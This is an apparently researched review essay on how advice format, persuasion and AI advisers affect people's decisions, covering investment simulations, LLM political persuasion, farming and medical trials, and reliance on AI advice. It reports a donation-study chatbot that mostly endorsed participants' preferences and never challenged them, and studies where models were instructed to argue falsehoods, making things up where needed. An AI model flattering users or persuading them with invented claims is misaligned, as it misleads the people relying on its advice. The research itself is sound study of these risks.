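A client who reads that a fund has a 10% chance of a serious loss may find that risk hard to imagine. A simulation can let the client draw possible results one at a time and see how often losses come up. *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays* (Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley, 2013) compared four ways of describing an investment's risk: numbers, simulated draws, a graph, and a "risk tool" that combined them. Participants who used the risk tool put more money into the risky fund than those who saw only a description.

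Taking more risk could help savers who are too frightened of shares, but it could be a mistake for someone who needs the money next year. Simulated draws can also mislead clients. If a serious loss happens one time in ten, a client who draws ten results has a 35% chance (0.9 to the power of 10) of never seeing one. Showing the full range of results on a graph, as the risk tool did, helps guard against this.

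In a later experiment, people invested over several rounds. Those who had only read a description took several rounds to invest about as much in the risky asset as those who had used a simulation. People therefore seem to have learned early from the simulation what they would otherwise have learned from their own results. That could be valuable for pensions, because a client can't practise by saving for retirement several times.

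Simulations of this kind contain no recommendation, so they don't test how much weight people give to advice. They change the client's own opinion. A client who becomes less afraid of shares may then find an adviser's recommendation to buy them less surprising, and move towards it without trusting the adviser more.

### A conversation or a written message

Large language models have made it much easier to test whether conversation is more persuasive than text, because the same model can write a message and hold a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison as part of three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after a model argued for a position the researchers had assigned it. Some participants talked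 to the model, and others read a 200-word message it had written.

Conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points (41%) further than its messages did. For the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points (52%). These figures imply that a message moved people by about 7 points and a conversation by about 10. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

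The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while most people can read 200 words in about one minute. Some of the advantage may come from the extra time spent on the topic, which reading a longer article could also add. Conversations can also include more facts. Comparing persuasion strategies, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, ten extra claims would account for the whole gap between conversation and message. However, one model made fewer than ten claims per conversation under most strategies, so extra facts probably explain only part of the gap.

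When the researchers gave models information about the participant beforehand, such as their initial opinion and the reasons for it, persuasion rose by only about 0.4 points on average. Conversation may still help because the model can respond to objections as they come up, but this experiment does not separate that benefit from the effects of the extra time and facts.

Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, found no advantage for conversation over reading. They asked 200 Hebrew speakers five yes-or-no policy questions, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. Participants then either discussed the questions on the messaging app Telegram or read a paragraph about each, and answered again. Either another person or a program based on GPT-4 held the discussion or wrote the paragraphs. People changed 19.2% of their answers after talking to the program and 18.4%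 after reading its paragraphs. They changed 23.6% after talking to a person and 21.2% after reading a person's paragraphs.

Havin and Kleinman interpret this as strong evidence that the format doesn't matter, but the experiment was small. Each group gave 250 answers, so the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and probably more because each person gave five of those answers. If conversation with the program had been 41% more effective than reading, an advantage as large as the one in the British experiments, people would have changed about 26% of their answers instead of 18.4%, and that difference would barely have stood out from chance.

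The measure was also less precise, because a participant who went from strong to weak support for a tax counted as unchanged, whereas a 100-point scale would have recorded the shift. Partners sometimes agreed with the participant from the start, and no group simply answered twice, so we don't know how many answers people would have changed anyway. The large British experiments are therefore better evidence, at least for political opinions.

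A meta-analysis may appear to settle the disagreement. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. They found no significant difference between eight comparisons that used a single message and four that used conversation. (Elsewhere in the paper, the split is seven and five.)

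But this test compares AI with human persuaders, and doesn't directly compare conversation with text. Suppose a written message moves people by 5 points and a conversation moves them by 10, whether the persuader is a human or an AI. The gap between AI and humans would be zero in both formats, so the test would find no difference even though conversation was twice as effective. When Hölbling and colleagues also controlled for the model and topic, conversation favoured AI over humans more than single messages did. They warn that this result may be an accident of fitting so many factors to only 12 comparisons.

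### Changing an opinion is different from taking advice

An adviser in an estimation experiment usually knows something the judge doesn't, so the judge can be wrong to ignore the advice. The political models argued for whatever position the researchers gave them, so a participant whose opinion didn't change was not necessarily making a mistake. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate. If the same happened with financial advice, clients would follow less reliable advice more closely.

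The political experiments also leave out one of the main benefits of a conversation with an adviser, which is that the pension client can mention the credit card debt and get different advice. A model with a fixed position can use the person's replies only to argue more persuasively, not to give better advice.

Agreeing with a political statement also requires no further action, so a 10-point change in opinion after nine minutes of conversation can't be used to predict how many pension clients would send in their forms.

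### The same facts in three formats

*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the format from the content. The study used five arguments for recycling and five for public transport, each with a supporting fact. The 43 participants received all five facts on one topic in an essay, a conversation with a chatbot or a text-based game. In the game, players decided what their character did next, and the facts came up as the story developed. All participants took a quiz on the facts a day later.

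| | Essay | Chatbot | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much people felt they had learned (out of 5) | 4.07 | 4.29 | 3.30 |
| Said the topic had become more important to them | 29% | 79% | 14% |
| Said their intention to act had increased | 29% | 29% | 21% |
| Correct quiz answers a day later (out of 5) | 2.07 | 2.93 | 2.60 |

Compared with the essay, the chatbot made people feel that the topic mattered more, but no more of them intended to act. Many already recycled or used public transport regularly, which left less room for improvement. Participants themselves reported how their intentions and sense of the topic's importance had changed, and nobody checked what they did afterwards.

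People who played the game felt they had learned less than people who read the essay, but they scored higher on the quiz. With only 14 or 15 people in each group, the differences in quiz scores could be due to chance. Alavi and colleagues gave every group the same facts, but the groups spent different amounts of time on them. Conversations lasted almost ten minutes and games about thirteen, while essay readers could finish within a few minutes. A proper test of conversation would need to give readers an equally long text or ask them to read the essay twice.

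### Better ratings, similar donations

In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, knowing that the researchers would carry out their decision if they won. Participants rated a chatbot (ChatGPT-5.5) above human advisers, but neither the chatbot nor the human advisers detectably changed how much participants gave.

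People rated the chatbot 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisers, and its advice more convincing by almost the same margin. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, a random person who talked to the chatbot would rate their adviser as more trustworthy than a random person who talked to a human about 74% of the time. Part of this advantage may reflect effort, since the chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation and the human advisers wrote 65. The human advisers were also ordinary participants with no expertise in charity.

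Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the experiment can't rule out modest effects. Compared with no advice, the chatbot's effect could plausibly have been anywhere from a reduction of about £10 to an increase of about £1.

This result does not rule out that people give extra weight to an adviser they trust. The chatbot and the human advisers suggested similar amounts when they named one, averaging £36.70 and £35.90. A participant who plans to give £26 and hears a suggestion of £36 would donate £29 if they gave the suggestion a weight of 0.3, and £31 if they gave it a weight of 0.5. Even this large difference in weight changes the donation by only £2, which is too little for this experiment to detect. Many participants also heard no amount, because the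 chatbot named one in only 64% of conversations and the human advisers in 33%.

The advisers also rarely disagreed with the participants. The chatbot endorsed what the participant wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers, and it never openly challenged anyone. Yet when the researchers asked the same model directly how it would split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it adjusted its advice to the participant. Such adjustment could help the pension client if it took account of the credit card debt, but not if it only reflected the client's preference to keep paying 5%.

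Participants who felt their adviser agreed with them also tended to see the adviser as less manipulative and more trustworthy. High ratings may therefore partly reflect advisers telling people what they want to hear. Studies that collect only ratings, such as the trial of the home-security tablet, can't show whether this is happening or whether people are more likely to act on the advice. For example, clients might give excellent ratings to a pension chatbot that assured them all that 5% was enough, even though the advice gave them no reason to change anything.

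## Randomised field trials: advice by phone, video and interactive tool

Farmers who get advice by text message, recorded call or video are slightly more likely to act on it than farmers who get no advice. When researchers gave everyone the advice and also let some people ask questions, being able to ask made no reliable difference to what people did. These farming trials took place between 2011 and 2019 in India and East Africa, where few farmers ever see an expert but most can be reached by phone. Medical trials mostly compare a new tool with ordinary care, and a trial at a German bank varied who appeared to give the advice rather than how it was delivered.

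### Delivering advice and improving its form

Suppose a pension company sends 1,000 randomly chosen clients a video recommending a contribution of 8%, and sends nothing to another 1,000. A year later, 14% of the clients who got the video have raised their contributions, compared with 10% of the others. The video worked, but a letter might have too. If the company also sends the same advice by letter to another 1,000 clients and 13% of them raise their contributions, then the advice itself accounts for three of the four extra percentage points and the video format for one.

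Small differences between media are hard to detect. A trial needs about 1,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 14%, but about 18,000 per group to distinguish 13% from 14%. An organisation that wants to know whether its programme works has little reason to pay for the larger trial, which may be why so few trials compare one medium with another.

Both comparisons are useful. If clients have never heard the recommendation, the company should send it by the cheapest method that reaches them. If they have heard and rejected it, the company needs to know whether another form would change their minds, which it can't learn from a comparison with clients who got nothing.

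### Advice compared with no advice

*Information and Communication Technologies to Provide Agricultural Advice to Smallholder Farmers* (Van Campenhout, Spielman and Lecoutere) reports a 2017 trial with maize farmers in eastern Uganda. The researchers used tablets to show 3,703 randomly chosen households a short film about growing maize, once before planting and again at planting time. Another 256 households watched a music video of traditional dancing instead. In the film, farmers similar to the viewers recommended planting single seeds 30 cm apart in rows 75 cm apart, weeding early, and using good seed and fertiliser together on a small plot.

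| | After the dance video | Change with the farming video |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the recommended spacing | 15.5% | +13.2 points |
| Used the recommended spacing | 2.6% | +6.2 points |
| Removed striga, a parasitic weed, early | 68.9% | +5.7 points |
| Used urea, a chemical fertiliser | 5.1% | +5.0 points |
| Used organic fertiliser | 16.2% | +7.3 points |
| Used hybrid seed | 29.4% | No detectable change |

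Households that saw the film also reported about 10.5% more maize per acre. They didn't harvest more maize in total, because they grew it on about 10.5% less land, which is consistent with the film's advice to start small. The evidence for the higher yield is weaker than that for the change in spacing, and all these figures rely on what farmers told interviewers.

Households in both groups were visited by someone with a tablet, so the visit alone can't explain the difference. But the control group's video showed dancers and gave no farming advice, and only 11% of control households had seen an agricultural adviser in the previous year. The trial therefore measures the effect of giving advice to people who rarely get any, and a leaflet or a talk might have worked as well as the film.

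Cole and Fernando (2020), in *‘Mobile’izing Agricultural Advice*, tested a more interactive service with 1,200 cotton-growing households in Gujarat, India. For two years, 800 of them got free access to Avaaj Otalo, a phone line that sent a weekly recorded message about weather, pests and crops. Farmers could also call, record a question and get a recorded answer from an agricultural expert, or listen to other farmers' questions and answers. The other 400 were not offered it.

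Farmers used and trusted the phone service, but it changed their farming much less. Nearly 90% of those with access called at least once, 40% asked a question, and the average farmer spent almost seven hours on the service. Their trust in advice by phone was about 5.8 points higher than the control group's on a ten-point scale. On an index of their use of recommended seeds, pesticides and fertilisers for cotton, they scored only 0.12 standard deviations higher than the control group. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen farmer with the service would outscore a randomly chosen farmer without it about 53% of the time.

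Even this small effect is uncertain. Cole and Fernando tested many outcomes, so some could look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, neither farmers' use of recommended inputs nor their knowledge improved by a statistically significant amount. Farmers spent about 8% more on inputs but had no systematic gain in yields or profits. An earlier draft, Cole and Fernando (2016), reported 28% higher cumin yields, and 8.6% higher cotton yields among farmers who got reminders to use the service. Other researchers have cited these gains, but the results in the final paper don't support them.

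The service may have helped in a way the index doesn't measure. After a year, farmers with access were about 7 percentage points less likely to name shopkeepers as their main source of advice on cotton pesticides. They had good reason to discount that advice. The shopkeepers earned commission, and when the researchers checked 36 nearby shops, the staff often recommended products that no longer worked against the main pests.

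The most precise estimates come from *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025), which combines six trials of text messages, with more than 128,000 farmers in Kenya and Rwanda. The messages recommended lime, which reduces soil acidity, and in four trials they also recommended particular fertilisers. The control groups got no messages. The researchers measured what farmers bought, using either an organisation's sales records or discount coupons that they gave to both groups.

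The messages multiplied the odds of following a recommendation by 1.22 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.29). If 10 in 100 farmers would have bought lime anyway, the messages would raise that to about 12, close to the average rise of 2 percentage points across the trials. Small trials can easily miss an effect of this size. The smallest of the six had 773 farmers, and its result for lime was compatible with either a large drop or a large rise in the odds.

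In one of the Kenyan trials, 30% of the farmers who got no messages still did what the messages advised, and the messages raised this to roughly 36%. So about five-sixths of the uptake among farmers who got messages would have happened without them. Some of the high uptake in the bank records might also have happened without advice.

The advice about lime was imperfect because it relied on soil tests from the surrounding area. Where the organisations recommended lime, 68% of tests showed soil that was too acidic for maize by the standard threshold, so a farmer with better soil may have been right to ignore the message. Following it unnecessarily would have cost little, since the extra spending on lime came to less than a dollar per farmer.

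### Adding a conversation, a hotline or a reminder

Several of the trials also gave some people an extra way to get the same advice. Comparing them with people who got the advice without the extra comes closer to isolating the effect of its form, because both groups had already received the content.

| Country | What everyone got | What some people also got | Extra effect on what farmers did |
|---|---|---|---|
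| Uganda | Farming video | Hotline with recorded advice | No reliable effect |
| Uganda | Farming video and hotline | Eight text reminders | No reliable effect |
| Kenya | Text messages | Phone call from a field officer | No significant difference |
| Kenya | Text messages | Offer of a phone call | No significant difference |
| India | Phone advice service | Yearly session in person | Rarely any difference |

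The phone calls in the Kenyan trial are the best test of interactivity. Fabregas and colleagues divided 5,890 farmers into a control group and three groups that got text messages. A field officer also phoned the farmers in one of those three groups. The officer gave no information beyond what was in the messages, but farmers could ask for clarification. The calls made farmers more aware of lime but did not make them significantly more likely to follow the advice.

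This result doesn't rule out a benefit from conversation. If the four groups were about the same size, the difference between any two has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The calls could therefore have added about 3 points, half the programme's overall effect of about 6, without the trial detecting it. A call also takes up a farmer's time and repeats the message, so even a clear benefit wouldn't have shown that the chance to ask questions was responsible.

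Few farmers took up the extra help. Only 13% of those offered a call asked for one, and fewer than 1% used a free hotline that came with three of the other text programmes. In Uganda, 2,414 of the households that saw the film got a flyer with a free number they could call to choose a topic from a menu and hear a recorded conversation about it. About 9% of them called.

Only 9% of those offered the hotline in the Ugandan trial called it, so the trial is better evidence about offering a hotline than about using one. Van Campenhout and colleagues' estimates suggest that offering it could have raised the use of the recommended spacing by at most 2 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for the film. But if the callers accounted for all of a 2-point rise, the effect on them would be more than 20 points. The trial can't rule out a benefit that large for people who use a hotline.

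One result favoured the hotline, but it is hard to believe. Households with the flyer were 4.1 percentage points more likely to plant hybrid seed. If calls caused this, hybrid use among callers must have risen by about 46 points (4.1 divided by 0.089). Only 35% to 38% of callers used hybrid seed, so calls can't have produced the whole effect unless many farmers rang from phones the researchers hadn't recorded. The flyer itself could have prompted some farmers to buy better seed, but the text reminders, which also recommended better seed, seemed to cancel the gain. Van Campenhout and colleagues suspect that the result was noise.

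In Gujarat, farmers used the phone service much more, and half of those with access also attended a yearly session with the advisers that lasted about two and a half hours. The researchers added the session in case farmers wouldn't trust an adviser they had never met. Farmers invited to it spent about an hour longer on the phone service over two years, but their other results rarely differed from those of farmers with the phone service alone. Cole and Fernando didn't test the hotline separately from the weekly messages, so we don't know how much of the service's small effect came from being able to ask questions.

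Only one other trial in this group of studies compared one medium with another. Van Campenhout and colleagues describe an experiment by Maredia and colleagues in Burkina Faso (2018), which tested animated videos on mobile phones against conventional ways of teaching farmers. Farmers learned from the videos but were no more likely to adopt the methods than farmers taught in the usual way.

In Fabregas and colleagues' trials, messages that created urgency, compared farmers with their neighbours or built their confidence worked about as well as plain ones. Detailed figures on local soil also made no detectable difference to purchases. Repeating the message once raised purchases slightly, but further repeats had no significant additional effect.

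The cost of the medium may therefore matter more than how well it persuades. Fabregas and colleagues estimate that sending three texts, at about a cent each, cost $1.50 for each additional farmer who tried lime. Field days, where farmers could visit test plots and talk to experts, raised lime purchases by 3.8 points, about twice as much as the texts, but cost $38 to $46 per additional farmer. The larger effect could come as much from the better evidence of seeing the crops as from meeting an expert.

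Paying the adviser had a much larger effect than any of these changes. One Acre Fund, which sells seed and fertiliser to farmers on credit, offered its field officers 50 cents for each farmer who adopted lime. Purchases rose by 13 percentage points, at a cost of $1.88 per additional farmer. The officers presumably worked harder to explain and sell lime, but they also had a reason to recommend it to farmers whose soil didn't need it. This is the same conflict of interest that makes people distrust financial advisers on commission.

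All of these services are simpler than what is now possible. The Ugandan hotline could only play recordings, and farmers in Gujarat had to wait for an expert to record an answer. A chatbot could reply at once and ask about a farmer's soil and budget. That might improve the advice, which the Kenyan calls did not try to do, but it won't help people who never call.

### Why knowledge moves more than behaviour

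In Uganda, the film raised knowledge of the right spacing by 13.2 percentage points and use of it by 6.2. The gap between knowledge and action was wider in East Africa's text-message trials. About 32% of farmers who received no messages recognised lime as a remedy for acidic soil. The messages multiplied the odds of knowing lime's purpose by 1.53, which would bring this share to about 42%, a gain of roughly 10 points. Purchases rose by about 2 points.

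A quiz measures only whether farmers remember the advice. To act on it, they must also believe it, have the money, find a shop that stocks the product and remember at the right time of year. In the Ugandan sample, the nearest farm shop was about 5 km away on average. If half of the farmers who learn the advice believe it, half of those can afford to follow it and four-fifths of those do so, a 10-point gain in knowledge produces a 2-point gain in action (10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8). Of the farmers who learn the advice but don't follow it, only those who don't believe it are discounting it.

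The measures can also widen the gap between knowledge and behaviour. Researchers write quiz questions about what they taught, so learning is easy to detect. Purchases depend on many things besides knowledge, and farmers who already follow a recommendation can't start following it. In the Ugandan trial, a household also counted as knowing the answer if either spouse got it right, even though the two might disagree about what to plant.

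However, the film seems to have done more than teach a fact. In the control group, 15.5% of households knew the recommended spacing and 2.6% used it, so at most about one in six of those who knew it put it into practice. Among households that saw the film, roughly 29% knew the spacing and 8.8% used it, or up to three in ten. Seeing other farmers succeed with the new spacing may have convinced some viewers, or watching someone do it may have made it easier to copy.

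People can also act on advice without learning much. Fabregas and colleagues found no sign that the texts worked better on farmers who had never heard of lime or the fertilisers. The effect faded after one season unless farmers got messages again. If the messages had worked only by teaching, one round should have been enough, so they probably also reminded farmers of something they already half intended to do. In Gujarat, farmers with the phone service spent about 20% more on seed, but their scores on a 44-question test rose by less than half a question.

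Self-reports can hide part of the gap between knowledge and behaviour. For lime, Fabregas and colleagues found larger effects in surveys than in purchase records. Some farmers may have bought lime elsewhere, but others seem to have misreported. In one trial, some farmers said they had used lime but hadn't redeemed their coupon. Of those who named a shop, 17% named one that had not stocked lime, compared with 9% of other farmers. The data on farming practices in Uganda and Gujarat come mostly from surveys, so the effects there may be somewhat smaller than they appear. It is somewhat reassuring that Cole and Fernando found that farmers' reports of how much they used the service matched its computer logs.

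### Patients who understand and decline

In farming trials, researchers usually want more people to follow the recommendation. Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or interactive programs that instead help people choose between medical options, such as whether to have a joint replaced. According to *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review from the medical research organisation Cochrane, an aid must at least set out the decision, describe the benefits and harms of each option, and help patients work out what matters to them.

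The review covers far more trials than exist in farming. Jenkins, in *Benefits of using decision aids highlighted in updated Cochrane review*, reports that it includes 209 studies with 107,698 participants and 71 kinds of decision. Patients who used an aid knew more about their options, judged the risks more accurately, felt better informed and made choices that more clearly matched their values. Consultations were not much longer.

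These results are strong evidence for giving patients structured information, but not for any particular medium. Cochrane's *Decision aids help people who are facing health treatment or screening decisions* compared the aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing. An interactive program that beats a brief chat with a doctor may do so because it contains the actual risks, which a printed sheet could also provide.

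Whether patients' choices match their values is a better test of a decision aid than how many choose the treatment. For example, of 100 patients offered a drug that slightly lowers their risk of a stroke but often causes muscle pain, 60 might want it if they understood the facts, and 40 might rather avoid the pain.

| | Usual care | Decision aid |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the drug, of the 60 who would want it | 45 | 54 |
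| Accept the drug, of the 40 who would not | 25 | 4 |
| Total who accept | 70 | 58 |
| Choices that match what the patient wants | 60 | 90 |

With the aid, uptake falls by 12 points, but 30 more patients get what they want. A hospital that judged the aid by uptake would abandon it. The patients who declined may have believed the doctor completely but cared more about the pain, like the couple who accept a genetic counsellor's figures but still want a child.

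Adherence, meaning whether patients keep taking a drug they have started, can mislead in the other direction. Suppose that 80% of the patients who want the drug keep taking it, but only 40% of those who start it reluctantly do. Under usual care, 70 patients start the drug and 46 of them (66%) keep taking it. With the aid, 58 start and about 45 (77%) keep taking it. Adherence appears to improve by 11 points, but only because the aid led most of the reluctant patients not to start, not because it helped anyone remember their tablets. A trial of an app or chatbot meant to improve adherence should therefore recruit patients who have already decided to take the drug, and then randomise them.

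Measuring the match is difficult because researchers have to rely on what patients say they value. A patient leaning towards surgery may say mobility matters most, partly to justify the choice. Since a decision aid also asks patients to think about their values, it could make their answers more consistent with their choices without improving the choices. Matching choices to values is still a more sensible goal than getting everyone to say yes.

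### The same quality of advice, with and without a banker

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) varied who customers of one of Germany's largest savings banks thought was advising them. They invited customers at two branches to invest in personal loans with money provided for the experiment. The trial followed the judge-adviser procedure for each of ten loans, and the advice covered whether to invest and how risky the loan was.

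The trial randomly assigned customers to one of three groups. The first received advice from an AI system trained on about a million past loans. The second received advice from a banker who had first seen the AI system's risk assessment. The third also received the banker's advice, but the label mentioned only the human.

The AI advice and the banker's advice were equally accurate, each right about seven of the ten loans. Advice counted as right if it recommended investing in a loan that the borrower repaid or avoiding one on which the borrower defaulted. The two advisers disagreed about two loans, and each was right about one of them.

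Even so, customers' final decisions agreed more with the advice when a banker had helped produce it, especially for riskier loans. Knowing that the banker had used AI made no significant difference. Yang and colleagues conclude that the effect did not come from a belief that people and AI work better together. A follow-up online experiment suggested that a human's involvement made people more comfortable with the advice but did not convince them that it was more accurate.

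This is useful evidence about AI advisers, but it doesn't test whether the medium of the advice matters, because the banker never talked to the customers about the loans. People in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues preferred a chatbot to human advisers, but those advisers were not experts, whereas a customer in a bank branch has reason to expect a banker to know about loans. Customers may also want someone to share responsibility if a risky investment goes wrong.

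In this trial, customers who relied more on the banker's advice ended up better off, but only because the advice was better than their own first decisions. The banker's involvement would have comforted them just as much if most of the recommendations had been wrong, and it did not help them find the three bad ones among the ten.

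## Reliance experiments: whether trust in AI advice tracks its correctness

More persuasive advice could have brought the German savings bank's customers up to seven correct decisions out of ten. To do better, they would also have had to learn to reject the three bad recommendations. If the adviser had been right about only four loans, the same persuasion would have left them with four correct decisions. So when the adviser can be wrong, getting people to follow more advice is the wrong goal. Researchers who measure separately how often people follow right and wrong advice often find that a new way of presenting it makes people follow more of both.

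### Showing what the advice is based on

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 real listings, with photographs, specifications and a verdict from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Three car experts had decided the right answers. Half the participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, while the other half also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone. The researchers hoped that disagreement between these verdicts would warn people to look more closely.

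| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts as well |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Corrected the AI when it was wrong | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| Correct decisions overall | 62.8% | 65.0% |

The separate verdicts made people agree with the AI more often whether or not it was right. Overall accuracy rose slightly because the AI was right about 75% of the listings, but the gain fell just short of statistical significance. People rejected the AI's verdict in 30.5% of cases, and about two-thirds of those rejections were mistakes, so on average they would have been more accurate if they had always followed the AI.

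Half of the participants in each group also got written explanations, which raised accuracy by 2.9 points. People with explanations followed correct advice more often than people without them (74.6% against 69.9%) and corrected wrong advice about as often (37.7% against 40.0%), but Mishra and colleagues found no clear evidence that explanations affected responses to correct and wrong advice differently. Participants did not answer before seeing the advice, so some of those who followed it would have given the same answer without it.

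When the separate verdicts disagreed, people behaved almost exactly as they did without them. On listings where the verdicts agreed, people followed correct advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but corrected wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). They seem to have taken agreement as proof that the AI was right, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that it was right 75% of the time whether its verdicts agreed or not. Both verdicts came from the same model, which could easily make the same mistake twice.

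Agreement may be a better sign of correctness outside this experiment. Participants couldn't discover that it was worthless here because they never learned which decisions were right. But *More Isn't Always Better* reports a similar pattern with panels of AI advisers. People relied too much on a panel that mostly agreed, and a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform.

### The break-even point

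Whether the separate verdicts help depends on how often the AI is right. The extra 4.9 points of following improve accuracy only in cases where the AI is right, and the lost 6.1 points of correction reduce it only where the AI is wrong. If the AI is right a share p of the time, the change in accuracy is:

4.9p − 6.1(1 − p)

This is zero when p = 6.1 / (4.9 + 6.1), or about 0.555, so the separate verdicts raise accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 55% of the time. If the AI is right 80% of the time, for example, people who see only the overall verdict would decide correctly 64.2% of the time (0.8 × 69.8 + 0.2 × 41.9).

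| How often the AI is right | Accuracy with overall verdict only | Accuracy with separate verdicts | Accuracy from copying the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64.2% | 66.9% | 80% |
| 50% | 55.9% | 55.3% | 50% |

At 50%, these figures equal the sensitivity score from the quiz with two advisers, on which 0.5 means someone can't tell right advice from wrong. People scored 0.56 without the separate verdicts and 0.55 with them, so they could tell the difference a little, and the verdicts didn't help.

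The break-even point is a rough estimate. Using either end of the confidence interval for lost correction would put it near 5% or near 70%. The results are also compatible with a display that makes people agree more often by the same amount for right and wrong advice, which would break even at exactly 50%. The calculation assumes that people would treat a worse AI the same way, which is plausible only if they don't find out how often it is wrong. It applies to yes-or-no choices, but with more options the break-even point is lower, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may still pick another wrong one.

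An AI's average accuracy can hide poor accuracy for some clients. Suppose a pension chatbot gives correct advice to 90% of clients with simple finances and 40% of clients with debts. If four-fifths of its clients have simple finances, it is right 80% of the time overall, and a display like this one would pass the test even though it would make decisions worse for clients with debts.

### What people can learn from an explanation

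In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could judge an AI's answers from its explanations. The 301 participants each read 40 answers to difficult questions and estimated the chance that each was right. The researchers calculated how often people gave a random correct answer a higher estimate than a random wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5, and people who read ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about likely errors that the explanations didn't convey.

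Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations, using older models from OpenAI and Google. People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their score for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the AI's stated confidence, with no reasons. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar gap between confidence and accuracy in a small test with GPT-4, also an older model. The 28 participants tried to predict its answers to follow-up questions. After they read the model's explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%.

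The wording of an explanation can help people judge an answer if it reflects the model's own probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues had the models open some explanations with "I am not sure" and others with "I am sure", regardless of how likely the answer was to be right. They then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people estimated the chance that an answer was right more accurately and were better at spotting wrong answers.

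Even so, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one. Such a warning is more useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask a specialist.

### Advisers that are always wrong

People could instead judge an AI by its record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most conditions the adviser was an AI system that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, making things up if necessary. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations.

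In the third experiment, the fifth conversation was about a question that the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The AI always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many participants gave up their correct answer after a conversation.

| The AI's record in the first four conversations | Participants learned the right answer each time | Participants got no feedback |
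|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong every time | 21% | 48% |

When participants got feedback, they trusted the AI much less after it had misled them four times, but without feedback its record made no detectable difference. In an earlier experiment without feedback, about 90% of participants adopted the AI's answer to the fifth question, which they had felt unsure about, regardless of the AI's record. They did so even though they rated the unreliable AI as somewhat less accurate afterwards.

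Feedback also had a downside. When the AI with a perfect record gave wrong advice, two-thirds of the participants abandoned a correct answer they had been sure of. They had good reason to trust the AI, and some would follow any reliable adviser into an occasional mistake. But users can safely rely on a good record only as long as the next question resembles the earlier ones.

Jones and colleagues then compared GPT-5 with human advisers who had the same instructions. Across all conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the humans 65% of the time. On the final question, human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for the AI. The gap looks smaller for the AI, but the difference could be due to chance.

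Few ordinary users will meet an assistant that tries to mislead them five times in a row, so the experiments are better evidence about how people defend themselves against bad advice than about how often they get it. Earlier studies with numerical estimates found that people could partly learn an adviser's quality without feedback. A date that is centuries off is easy to recognise as wrong, but a wrong choice between two options is harder to spot when it comes with a convincing argument.

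### Losing the option to say "I don't know"

People can decline to answer when they don't know, which protects them from acting on a guess. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that tested whether AI advice removes this protection. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon, because the AI model nearly always got these wrong.

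Participants declined to answer 36% of the questions in the first experiment and 44% in the second when they couldn't consult the AI, but only 6% and 3% when they could. Across the conditions that didn't reward accuracy, participants answered only 9.2% of questions correctly with AI, compared with 27.5% without it. In the experiment that measured confidence, confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

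This is very different from the usual finding that people move about a third of the way towards advice. Many participants probably had no opinion about the turtle, so they had no answer of their own to favour over the AI's. That can't explain everything, because the drop in correct answers means that some people gave up correct answers they would otherwise have given.

Paying for accuracy helped somewhat. In one experiment, participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, with a reminder before every question. They consulted the AI less often and declined to answer more often, but they still declined only 8% of the time, compared with 41% among people without AI. Based on the published averages, people with AI lost about 6 cents per question and people without it lost about half a cent, whereas declining every question would have cost them nothing.

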